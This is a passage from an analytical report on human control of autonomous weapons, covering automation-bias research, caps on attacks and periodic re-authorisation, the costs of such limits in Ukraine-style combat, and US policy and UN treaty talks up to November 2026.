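Ding (2024), in the *Texas National Security Review*, disagrees that a better Army culture would have prevented the accidents. He blames a disconnect between the soldiers who used the Patriot and the contractors who wrote its software. Hawley also thinks the problem began years earlier, with designers who left operators to handle whatever the software couldn't, without checking that they were able to. But the two explanations call for different remedies. If Ding is right, better training for reviewers will achieve little unless they also have a say in how the system works.

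Scharre sees the shootdowns partly as evidence for human control. The crews made mistakes, but people could stop the system afterwards, whereas a fully autonomous Patriot might have shot down many more aircraft. A near-miss the day after the Tornado was lost supports his view. An American F-16 pilot found that a Patriot radar had locked onto his aircraft, and he destroyed the radar. Nobody can know what a fully autonomous Patriot would have done, but the problem clearly extended beyond a single battery and a single night.

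### Experiments on automation bias

Psychologists call the crews' problem automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Hawley writes in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* that, as a result, "control responsibility is ceded to the machine".

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured the effect in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students performed a simulated flying task, some with a computer that alerted them to important events. When the computer failed to flag an event, the students who relied on it missed the event about 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for students who had only the ordinary gauges. When the computer recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it and the researchers had told them the gauges were completely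 reliable.

If the drone's reviewers missed failures 65 per cent of the time, the expected number of wrong attacks would be about 4.7. The experiment tested students in a laboratory, so trained soldiers might miss failures at a different rate, but it shows that having correct information on the same screen may not be enough for reviewers to notice them.

A more recent experiment, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024) by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, came closer to a decision about targets. In two studies, more than 500 people briefly saw pictures marked as showing enemies or civilians, then had to remember how one of the pictures had been marked and decide whether to fire a missile at it. A robot then gave its opinion, which was random. When it disagreed with them, people usually changed their minds. Their first answers were right about 70 per cent of the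 time, and their final answers only about 50 per cent. The task was deliberately hard, so it made sense for people to look for help.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a larger and more varied group in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft and let them change their answers after advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew the most. People also relied more on an adviser when told it was highly tested. This is a problem for armies, which would normally want operators to know that a weapon has passed demanding tests.

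Expertise reduces automation bias but does not remove it. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed breast scans with help from what they believed was an AI system. Inexperienced and very experienced radiologists were both right about 80 per cent of the time when the system's suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20 per cent for the inexperienced and about 45 per cent for the very experienced. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a similar problem in aviation, where the design of the controls contributes to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

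All of these experiments tested people who could see a machine's advice when they made a judgement. A reviewer who renews a weapon's permission sees what it has already hit, which may make errors easier to spot. But the reviewer may rely on the weapon's own camera and labels to know what it hit.

### What could make reviews more reliable

After the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board called for operators to have more control over the system, which it said would require changes to the software, displays and training. It wanted crews to practise on confusing situations that included surprises. Training has some experimental support. In a follow-up study in 2000, Skitka and colleagues warned some participants about automation bias and trained them to avoid it. These participants followed fewer wrong instructions from the computer, but were just as likely to miss events that the computer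 did not flag.

An army could also keep training its reviewers during real operations. Airport security systems insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage to keep staff alert and measure how many weapons they miss. A re-authorisation system could do the same with recordings of failed attacks, as long as a renewal given in a test couldn't reach a real weapon. If reviewers caught all 30 test failures, the 3/n rule would put their miss rate for similar failures below about 10 per cent.

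Independent information may help a reviewer more than extra effort, because even a careful reviewer can't see an error that the data don't reveal. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction because he judged that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Scharre explains that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches. Petrov's reason for doubt came from outside the system, so the fault couldn't affect it.

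The Patriot crews had few independent sources of information. The Defense Science Board found that the military's air defence systems shared information so poorly that a battery could be "very much alone". For drones, an independent source might be another aircraft's camera or soldiers on the ground. A second camera helps less if the same recogniser interprets both pictures.

Workload can undermine re-authorisation. Suppose 500 drones each need their authorisation renewed every 15 minutes, and a proper review takes two minutes. The reviews would take 4,000 minutes every hour, enough to occupy 67 people without a break. If one person had to do them all, each review would last less than two seconds. An army without enough reviewers has to launch fewer drones or let some wait for renewal.

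Too little work is also a problem. After the shootdowns, the general in charge of Army air defence asked Hawley's organisation how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Short shifts and the recorded failures would both help.

Adding a second reviewer may not reduce the number of wrong attacks. In the 2000 study by Skitka and colleagues, two-person crews made as many errors of both kinds as people working alone. If two people did review the drone independently, each with a 50 per cent chance of catching the failure, and either could refuse, the chance that at least one caught it would be 75 per cent, and the expected number of wrong attacks would fall from 3.75 to about 2.7.

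The Army tried something similar with the Patriot, testing new software together with a larger command team. It had concluded that two people in a van could no longer manage the job. Hawley (2007) reports that friendly shootdowns and the conditions that cause them were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. The unit's training had gone badly, so the test is weak evidence of how a well-prepared team would have done. A second reviewer is most likely to help if they work separately, see different evidence and don't know the first reviewer's answer.

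### Does re-authorisation give people meaningful control?

Many governments and campaigners say that weapons should remain under "meaningful human control", a phrase that Article 36, a British non-profit, has promoted since 2013. It has become popular partly because it is easy to understand and partly because people can support it even if they disagree about what it requires. The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

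Amoroso and Tamburrini try to make the idea more precise by giving the human three roles. The person must act as a fail-safe, preventing unlawful attacks when the machine goes wrong. Somebody must be accountable if an unlawful attack happens anyway. And a moral agent, not a machine, must make the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

Periodic re-authorisation partly fulfils the first role. It can stop a failure from repeating, but it can't prevent wrong attacks before the first review.

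Re-authorisation can make accountability clearer. A commander who launched a weapon 12 hours ago can plausibly say that nobody could have foreseen its mistake. Someone who renewed its permission just after seeing pictures of two burning buses would find that harder to claim, especially if the system recorded what was on the screen. But the person who renews permission may also be blamed for other people's mistakes. After the F/A-18 was shot down, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he hadn't stopped the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Holding the reviewer accountable is fair only if they had the information and time to refuse.

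The third role is the hardest to fulfil. When a reviewer permits two more attacks, nobody has decided that a particular person should die in either of them. This may matter little for an attack on an unmanned radar, but it matters a great deal to critics who think that letting a machine choose to kill violates human dignity, even if the machine makes no mistakes.

Amoroso and Tamburrini want a person to choose the target as a general rule, with or without suggestions from a program. They would let states agree on exceptions. For example, a program could select targets that people had already identified when planning the attack, if a person then approved them, and people could merely supervise weapons that defend occupied bases or vehicles against incoming missiles. They rule out weapons that select and attack targets with no human involvement after launch, which is how a drone operates between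 two renewals of its authorisation unless someone is watching it. They also treat learned control and long searches for targets as reasons to require more human control, so most of the weapons discussed here would fall under their general rule.

There is also a practical argument for approving each attack. Suppose the reviewer checks each target before the drone fires and catches the failure half the time. The first wrong attack then has a 50 per cent chance of happening, the second 25 per cent, and so on, for an expected total of about one, compared with 3.75 under re-authorisation after every two attacks. People may decide less carefully when they have to approve every attack, but the catch rate would have to fall below about 17 per cent before this did worse than re-authorisation after every two.

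*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by the American advocacy group ARI, calls on Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement in decisions to use lethal force. It argues that autonomy is most useful in the conditions where AI is most fragile and automation bias is strongest. This is a good reason to distrust autonomous weapons in those conditions. But if automation bias is that strong, it also weakens the human check that the law would require, and the Tornado's crew may have died despite such a check.

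A cap on the number of attacks comes closer to human control over targets when the permission is narrow. A commander who authorises "two attacks on the column of trucks now on that road, within the next five minutes" comes close to choosing the targets, and can hardly deny having chosen them. Authorising "two attacks on any military vehicle in the district before dark" sets the same cap but leaves the choice of targets to the software.

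## What the limits cost in combat

A drone with permission for two attacks in five minutes may find a third enemy truck in the sixth minute. Soldiers who object to hard limits worry that people on their own side could die in such cases because the weapon had to wait for human re-authorisation.

### Many targets at once

Time is shortest in defence against missiles and drones. Scharre writes that a large salvo could overwhelm human operators, and that more than 30 countries have therefore acquired defences with a mode that fires unless a person intervenes. He compares this to chess, where in 2016 a human partner could still improve a program's play in slow games but added nothing with only 30 to 60 seconds per move.

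Russian attacks on Ukraine show how little time defenders may have. Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 drones fly at 500 to 600 kilometres per hour, according to *One click from operator* (Euromaidan Press, 2026). Ukraine's success rate against jet drones had just reached 55 per cent in September, according to *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026).

Suppose 24 such drones approach a base together at 600 kilometres per hour. (The other numbers here are assumptions.) The base's missiles have a range of 10 kilometres, so it has one minute to stop the drones. Its launcher can fire every 1.5 seconds, or 40 times in that minute, and each missile has a 75 per cent chance of hitting. If we ignore the missiles' flight time, the base needs 32 shots on average to destroy all the drones, and has about a 99 per cent chance of doing so in time.

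With a cap of eight shots, the launcher reaches its limit in 12 seconds. If a person then takes 15 seconds to renew the authorisation each time, the launcher fires only 20 times in the minute.

| Arrangement | Shots in one minute | Drones expected to get through |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, or a cap of 40 | Up to 40 | Almost none |
| Cap of 8, with a new 15-second review starting at each renewal | Up to 32 | About 1 |
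| Cap of 8, with a 15-second review after the eighth shot | 20 | 9 |
| A person approves every shot, taking 5 seconds each time | 12 | 15 |

Many of the drones that get through do so while the launcher waits for the reviewer to renew its authorisation. If the reviewer starts work on the next renewal straight away, about one drone gets through instead of nine, but the reviewer has to judge the shots while the launcher is still firing.

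The limit can be set to suit the task. A cap of 40 does not weaken this base's defence, and the commander can still restrict the launcher to fast objects flying towards the base. But a high cap leaves friendly aircraft at risk, as the Patriot shootdowns showed. The American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, automatically marks a no-fire zone around friendly aircraft, but a person still checks each target before the system fires.

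Ukraine is also trying to speed up approval. In June 2026 its defence ministry announced a combat test of an interceptor drone whose operator selects an incoming drone with one click. Software handles 95 per cent of the process, according to UNN's *Next-generation interceptors*. If approval in the example took two seconds instead of five, the base could fire 30 times and only about two drones would get through.

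Speed is a much weaker argument against limiting weapons that attack people. Scharre points out that attackers on foot move so slowly that the time needed to approve a shot hardly matters. A low cap is therefore less of a disadvantage for these weapons. It also makes sense in populated areas, where each mistake is likely to kill more civilians.

### One decision, forty attacks

Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, makes a related objection in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). His example is the CBU-105, a bomb that releases 40 small "skeets" over a group of vehicles. Each skeet finds and attacks a vehicle by itself within seconds. If a person had to approve or stop every attack, the bomb would need 40 operators. Work concludes that a blanket rule requiring live supervision is "neither realistic nor desirable".

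This is a good argument against approving every attack, but a much weaker one against caps. One release can count as one authorisation for 40 attacks. The bomb already limits the number of attacks, and the skeets have only seconds to search at most about 15 acres. Work accepts limits on area and time, and supports intermediate human checks "when feasible and valuable", but he objects to making those checks compulsory for every weapon.

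### When the link is cut

Jamming is a harder problem for re-authorisation. *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, an article in a US military journal, argues that weapons will need looser human control on missions that are too dangerous for people and can't feasibly be controlled remotely. Designers then have to decide what a weapon may do when it loses contact. Scharre describes three options.

| Design | Whom it may attack after losing contact | How it may defend itself |
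|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Only targets that a person has already approved | Jamming and other non-lethal means |
| Fail-dangerous | Only targets that a person has already approved | Limited, proportionate lethal force |
| Fail-deadly | Any target its software selects | Lethal force |

A "fail-safe" weapon may therefore still kill people after losing contact, as a cruise missile does when it hits the target it was launched at.

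A drone with a cap and a time limit is fail-deadly until its allowance runs out, and then it holds its fire, so the effect of jamming depends on how much allowance is left. If a drone needs renewal every 15 minutes and must cross a jammed area for 40, it will be unable to fire for at least the last 25 minutes. An enemy who knew this could disarm a whole fleet by jamming it for 15 minutes.

A commander who expects jamming can authorise a 45-minute search before the drone enters the area and keep the cap at two attacks. This is somewhat less safe, because the drone will search for longer without review, but it can still make no more than two wrong attacks. Supervision cannot guarantee such a limit, because a remote "kill switch" works only while the link works and the weapon still responds to commands (Defense One, 2015).

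Jamming also rarely cuts off all communication. Scharre expects capable armed forces to have jam-resistant links with limited range and bandwidth, which would let someone in a nearby vehicle approve targets for drones flying ahead. A renewal is a very short message, but the reviewer also needs pictures from the drone.

Scharre thinks keeping the link will usually be less risky overall. An enemy could hack it, but malicious software can also get into a weapon during maintenance, for example on a USB stick, and without a link nobody could then regain control.

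Jamming also interferes with area limits, because a drone that can't establish its position can't determine whether it is inside its permitted area. A strict limiter would block every shot until the drone could establish its position again. Better navigation equipment could reduce this problem. Russian guided bombs became significantly more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, and researchers attribute this to upgraded satellite navigation, according to Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026).

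### What Ukraine's drones do without a link

Most of the evidence from Ukraine concerns drones that finish an attack on a target a person has chosen. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, says operators often lose the signal just before impact, according to HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. With "target lock", the operator marks the target on the video and the software follows it for the last few seconds. Jamming can cut the signal, and so can a steep dive in the case of one type of drone that communicates through Starlink satellites.

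A Ukrainian deputy minister told Janes that operators typically select the target from 500 to 1,000 metres away, about the range at which Russian tactical jamming works. A drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds, so it could finish its attack well within a one-minute limit.

Target lock seems to help a great deal, though the published evidence is thin. RBC-Ukraine reported that the first ten launches with one such module, the TFL-1, all hit their targets. With so few launches, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The head of the company that makes the module claims that it makes strikes two to four times more effective and raises a drone's cost by only 10 per cent, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine just put AI into its FPV drones and they're already winning*. This is a seller's estimate, but if it is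 right, forbidding drones to finish an attack without a link would make them between half and three quarters less effective. A limit only on choosing new targets would still allow target lock.

In September 2026, Ukraine ran a larger trial, described in LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026). Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, acquire a moving target from more than 500 metres away, and hit it after the pilot had let go of the controls. Six of the seven companies passed by hitting the target at least twice in three attempts, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель*. That is an easy standard, since a drone that hits on only half its attempts would have a 50% chance of passing. Each attempt involved one moving target, so the trial is evidence that the drones could follow a vehicle, but not that they could tell a troop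 carrier from a bus.

There is less evidence of drones choosing freely among targets. One expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes a drone that an operator guides to an area, where it searches for a target by itself if it loses contact. He warns that an error on a 200-kilometre flight could make such a drone a danger to friendly troops or civilians. Another expert sees signs of AI target selection in nearly every video of Ukraine's long-range strikes on Russian supply lines, but a video alone can't show what a person had selected beforehand.

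CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukrainian systems typically do not find, select and attack targets entirely by themselves. According to Valle's *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (2026), pilots were still flying drones to their targets by hand in June 2026, and Valle doubts that full autonomy would even be militarily desirable. Ukraine's experience therefore strongly supports letting a drone finish an attack without a link, but gives little reason to let it keep picking new targets.

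### An opponent without limits

A commander who favours limits may still fear an opponent who has none. If both sides' drones carry eight missiles each, but one side's must stop for re-authorisation after firing two, each of the other side's drones can fire four times as many missiles before that permission is renewed.

The Pentagon used a version of this argument when it revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. It did not publish the document, but Bloomberg reviewed it and NDTV carried the report. The Pentagon wrote that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It described a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to ones in which AI initiates them and a person monitors. It also warned against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight.

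A Pentagon official, asked about the revision, said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the doctrine, because the doctrine concerns what future wars may require and the official was describing the present. But the statement can be true only if "AI" excludes older automation, since the Patriot and the Navy's Aegis system both have modes that select and attack targets under human supervision.

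The Pentagon is also reorganising to use more uncrewed weapons. It wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to be ready for initial operations by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Many of those weapons could still require human approval, so the reorganisation doesn't by itself mean giving up limits.

How much an opponent gains by dropping limits depends on what its extra attacks hit. Firing six more missiles is an advantage if they destroy enemy vehicles, but not if the drone is mistaking its own side's vehicles for the enemy's. There is also more to gain from hacking or deceiving a weapon that has no limits. A force facing very fast weapons needs a fast defence, but it can set a high cap for defence and still keep low caps on its own attacks.

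Scharre predicted in a *Foreign Affairs* article excerpted by CNAS (2024) that competition between the two sides would likely lead to war "executed at machine speed and beyond human control". Unlike those who would drop limits, he called for governments to agree on practical regulations even if a complete ban is unrealistic.

### Costs to civilians and friendly troops

Limits can also lead to the deaths of the people they are meant to protect. If the base in the example were a city, nine drones would reach it because the launcher had to wait for a reviewer.

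Work adds that strict supervision rules could lead commanders to use cruder weapons. Half of the bombs American bombers dropped on Germany in the Second World War fell more than 3,300 feet from the target, so the Air Corps sent up to 1,000 bombers at a time. Modern guided weapons typically miss by tens of feet at most. Work also cites an analysis that attributes about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan to mistaken identification, mostly by human operators.

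These are serious points, but a weapon can be precise without choosing its own targets. A satellite-guided bomb flies to coordinates a person selected. Limits on autonomous targeting would push commanders towards unguided bombs only if those commanders had no precise alternative. Software that helps people identify targets could also prevent some human mistakes, even if it cannot fire a weapon.

Armed forces have their own reasons for caution, because a weapon that attacks the wrong target may kill friendly troops. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States developed LOCAAS, a small flying weapon that could search 62 square miles for mobile missile launchers. It worked in tests, but according to CNAS, the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially on longer or wider searches. A data link would have allowed further human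 input, such as re-authorisation, but would have made the weapon more expensive and created new vulnerabilities.

Scharre's patrol drone raises a similar conflict. It could start a war by firing during a crisis, but he notes that commanders might still want it to be able to defend itself if an enemy jams its link. He concludes that the military need for an autonomous weapon must be "quite high" to justify the risk.

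### Measuring whether a limit is worth its cost

Let C be the average number of deaths per mission that a limit causes by blocking shots the force needed. Let p be the chance that the weapon's software fails on a mission, and S the number of deaths the limit prevents when it does. The limit saves more lives than it costs if:

p × S > C

The cap of eight shots with early reviews lets about one more drone through per raid. If each drone that gets through kills one person on average, C is 1. If the cap saves three friendly aircraft with two crew each when the software fails, S is 6. The cap is then worth having only if the software fails in more than one raid in six. An army whose software fails that often should replace it, and one with more reliable software should raise the cap.

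Now take a drone that hunts vehicles, carries eight missiles and has a cap of two attacks. Suppose the cap lets some enemy vehicles escape, which leads to 0.01 more deaths per mission. If the software fails and a reviewer notices after two attacks, the cap prevents six wrong attacks. At five deaths each, S is 30, so the cap is worth having if the software fails more than once in 3,000 missions. By the 3/n rule, it would take about 9,000 failure-free test missions to show that failures are rarer than that.

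The formula gives every death equal weight, which a government might not do. It also leaves out the risk of escalation. But it shows what an army would need to measure.

To estimate C, the army could have each limiter record every shot it blocks, then investigate what happened to the target and to the people it threatened. It would also need to know how long jamming usually lasts, since a 15-minute limit has little effect if most interruptions last two minutes. And it should record which weapon commanders used when a limit ruled out their first choice, to test Work's prediction about cruder weapons.

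Estimating p and S would require counting wrong attacks and finding out whether they happen one at a time or in runs, because a cap helps mainly with runs. Ukraine's tenfold rise in AI-guided hits can't provide these estimates, because it leaves out mistakes.

An army could get some of these figures before a war by replaying the same recorded raids under different caps, adding jamming to some replays and secretly adding software failures to others. It could then compare the number of attackers that got through against the number of friendly aircraft and civilian vehicles the weapon would have hit.

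## Limits in military policy and international law, and how they could be checked

The main American rule on autonomous weapons already limits where and how long they may operate and provides for a kind of re-authorisation, but it doesn't cap the number of attacks. Apart from the rules on mines, no treaty has been written specifically for autonomous weapons. In November 2026 governments gave themselves two more years to develop an international instrument on these weapons, but left open whether it would be legally binding.

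### The Pentagon's directive

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its attacks within a time and area that match what its commander and operator intend. If the weapon can't do so, it must either end the attack or "obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

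Suppose a commander gives a drone one hour to search the 5 by 3 kilometre rectangle from the earlier examples. If the hour runs out during an attack, the drone has to break off or ask a person. Here, a limit on time or area triggers re-authorisation. Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, points out that the previous version, from 2012, limited only time. He led the group that drafted it, and he reads the new wording as a ban on fielding autonomous weapons that are "unbounded in time and geography".

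The limits can still be very wide, because the commander chooses them. A limit of twelve hours over a whole province would satisfy the directive if the commander intended it. A drone with eight missiles could also fire all of them in the first ten minutes without further human approval. The directive requires protection against tampering but not a separate component to enforce the limits, so a weapon's own targeting software could keep track of the time, in which case the time limit would not be a hard limit. Scharre adds that "sufficient confidence" is a softer requirement than the old version's "ensure".

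Testers have to try the weapon in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries" and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. After any later change to the software, they have to check that critical safety features still work. The directive doesn't state an acceptable failure rate, which is the hardest number to set. Instead, it makes a senior official responsible for establishing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". Scharre expected these thresholds to help answer how safe a weapon must be before officials approve it. The glossary explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", not "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". This is reasonable, since a weapon has to be able to fire to protect anyone.

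One requirement is that the controls clearly show which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take by itself. This addresses the mistake that killed the American pilot in 2003, when an officer didn't realise that making his launchers ready would let them fire.

Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before troops receive them. The main exceptions are supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles by attacking objects, not people. The 2012 version of the policy exempted such a weapon only if it was in the same place as the people it protected, who could shut it down by hand. The 2023 version dropped that condition, so a supervised air defence system on an uncrewed ship can skip the senior review. It must still undergo testing and stay within the limits on time and area.

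Outsiders know little about how the review works in practice. As of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through it, according to a congressional research report cited by Human Rights Watch (2023). When asked in January 2023 whether any had done so since, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

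### Pressure to move faster

A directive is an internal rule, so the Pentagon's leaders can change it without asking Congress. In January 2026 Hegseth signed an AI strategy requiring officials to put the "any lawful use" terms that Anthropic had refused into AI contracts. The strategy also created a board that can waive internal requirements that slow AI projects. In principle, such a board could waive parts of the directive.

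The directive nevertheless still seems to be in force. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), published that summer, describes its review process as existing policy. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026 anticipates completely autonomous systems, but the directive sets conditions for building and using such systems and has never banned them.

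A later memorandum shortened some of the checks. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that on 28 September Hegseth set a target of ten days for legal reviews of weapons that shoot down drones, counted from when the lawyers have the information they need. The armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. If the weapon contains a learned recogniser, somebody has to decide whether retraining it counts as a material change. Commanders must also weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, which is fair because people can die while a useful defence is under review.

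### The Senate's text

On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the defence authorisation act for 2027, the yearly law that sets military policy. The draft would write the directive's review process into law, so that a future secretary could not simply cancel it. According to the Arms Control Association, it would also require that:

- human operators can supervise a weapon, and can intervene or terminate its operation;
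- fail-safe mechanisms let people take manual control;
- the people in control get adequate data on what the weapon is doing;
- the military keeps records of the data and logic behind each choice of target;
- a central repository collects reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The last two would supply some of the figures an army needs to judge whether a limit's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The draft would also bar the military from using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

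None of these provisions caps ammunition, and letting operators stop a weapon is only supervision. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The office that would have to check the weapons in realistic conditions faced a proposed budget cut of two thirds.

The committee approved the draft, but a draft becomes law only after the full Senate passes it, the House of Representatives agrees to it and the president signs it. Provisions often change or disappear during this process.

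### Legal reviews of a weapon that changes

International law already requires many states to check new weapons. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before development and a full one before fielding.

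A review of a rifle stays valid for years because the rifle keeps working in the same way, but a learned controller may change. Under the directive, an approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. A drone trained to recognise tanks would need a new review if developers retrained it to recognise people. It is less clear whether 20 small updates would require one if no version differs substantially from the one before, even though the last may differ greatly from the first.

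The directive also requires developers to show that they can reprogram a weapon quickly to correct unintended behaviour. This is sensible, but reviews can fall behind when software changes often. Suppose an army retrains its recogniser every week to keep up with enemy camouflage, and a legal team needs ten days for each review. In a year the army produces 52 versions and the team reviews about 36 of them. More lawyers would solve that problem, but they would not be enough for a weapon that learns after launch, because they would have to judge every controller it might learn.

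Hard limits can reduce what a reviewer has to check. A limiter that allows at most two shots, within an hour and inside a set rectangle, stays the same when the network is updated, so a reviewer can rely on it for every later version. For a weapon that attacks radars in a part of the sea without civilian ships, the limits might provide most of the argument that its use is lawful. If the weapon were used over a town, the reviewer would still need to know how the network responds to civilian vehicles such as buses.

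A legal review also does little to reassure other countries. Each state reviews its own weapons, and few publish the results.

### What the Red Cross wants a treaty to contain

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and limits the rest. In a paper for the UN expert group, the ICRC (2026) argued that the group's draft was already a sufficient basis for negotiations. It asked the group to add a ban on targeting people directly and a rule that autonomous weapons may attack only "military objectives by nature".

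Under the law of war, some objects are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and air defence radars. Others become lawful targets only because of how they are used, such as a school that soldiers are firing from. A target profile can describe a tank's shape or a radar's signal, but not how a building is being used. The ICRC's rule would therefore keep autonomous weapons from making many of the decisions they are worst at. It would presumably have ruled out the attack in Zaporizhzhia, because a petrol station's propane tanks are not military by nature.

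The rule wouldn't make recognition reliable. A drone allowed to attack only tanks can still mistake a bulldozer for one. For that reason the ICRC also wants limits on duration, area and scale, though it doesn't propose figures. The 1996 rules on scattered mines do contain figures, such as 30 days for self-destruction, but a mine does only one thing. Autonomous weapons vary too much for a single time limit, because one short enough for a drone over a city would be too short for a sensor-guided mine at sea.

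Armies would lose more from the ban on targeting people, because soldiers on foot are among the main targets of drones in Ukraine. Someone who agrees with Arkin could also argue that a machine better than soldiers at sparing civilians ought to be legal. The ICRC answers that whether a person may lawfully be attacked depends on their conduct, which can change in seconds.

### What the expert group agreed in September

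In 2023 the members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons told a group of government experts to write "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The experts were to draft the content of an agreement before anyone decided whether it would be binding.

The same group had already agreed in 2023 that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. "Scale" could cover the number of attacks, but the 2023 wording set no maximum and didn't require a person to renew permission after a given number of attacks.

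On 5 September 2026 the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had reached consensus on the elements. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) noted that the text was not yet public. A machine-generated United Nations transcript of the group's last session records how the chair and one government understood it.

The chair explained that the description of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system "is capable of", and that the group had considered proposals based on its purpose or main function but not adopted them. The chair's December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had likewise described a system that "can identify, select, and engage a target". A sentry gun that normally waits for approval would seem to fit this description if it can also fire without it. The American directive relies more on intention, exempting a semi-autonomous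 weapon from senior review if it has no mode in which it is "intended" to work autonomously.

The chair also distinguished a group of targets that people have chosen, such as "that formation of tanks", from a class of targets from which the machine chooses, such as "any tank". The American directive makes the same distinction in almost the same terms. Under both texts, a commander who authorises two attacks on the trucks now on a particular road has picked the targets, while one who authorises two attacks on any military vehicle in the district has launched an autonomous weapon.

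Turkey then stated for the record that it understood paragraph 36(d) of the elements as allowing autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". If that is right, a weapon that stays within its authorised time and area needs no further permission, and the paragraph probably concerns weapons that go beyond them. Turkey also denied that references to human control require "constant direct human control" in every phase of use. Its reading allows periodic re-authorisation but does not require it.

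### The conference in November

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the elements. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed negotiating a binding agreement. The conference agreed instead that the expert group should develop an instrument over the next two years. The group will also recommend what legal force the instrument should have, and Anews reports that a binding protocol remains possible.

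Support for a treaty is broad, though the published tallies count different things. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's tally halfway through the conference. In October, 163 states had backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee that the ICRC describes as calling for negotiations on an instrument. Automated Decision Research records that in September 2025 Brazil told the expert group, on behalf of 42 countries, that they were "ready to move ahead towards negotiations" on the basis of the draft.

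The opponents include several of the states that make such weapons. HeadTopics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons* names the United States, Russia and Israel, and reports that Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings. Russia has long argued in its papers to the expert group that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. The United States has also said that the law of war already covers these weapons, and has preferred voluntary commitments. In 2023 it launched a political declaration on military AI, under which states should be able to switch off systems that show unintended behaviour. Turkey said at the September session that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

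Existing law leaves each state to decide how long an autonomous weapon may search and how many attacks it may make. Opponents of a new treaty are right that it would add little if it only repeated existing law. A treaty that limited time, area or scale would add new constraints, which may be partly why states that own the weapons resist it.

Because the convention works by consensus, any member can block a text. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere and adopt a treaty by majority, as others did with anti-personnel mines in 1997. That treaty would probably have stricter rules but lack the signatures of the largest military powers, which supporters may get if they stay in the convention and accept weaker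 rules. A Brazilian ambassador at the conference described the difficulty as a balancing act between the countries that have the power and those that have the majority.

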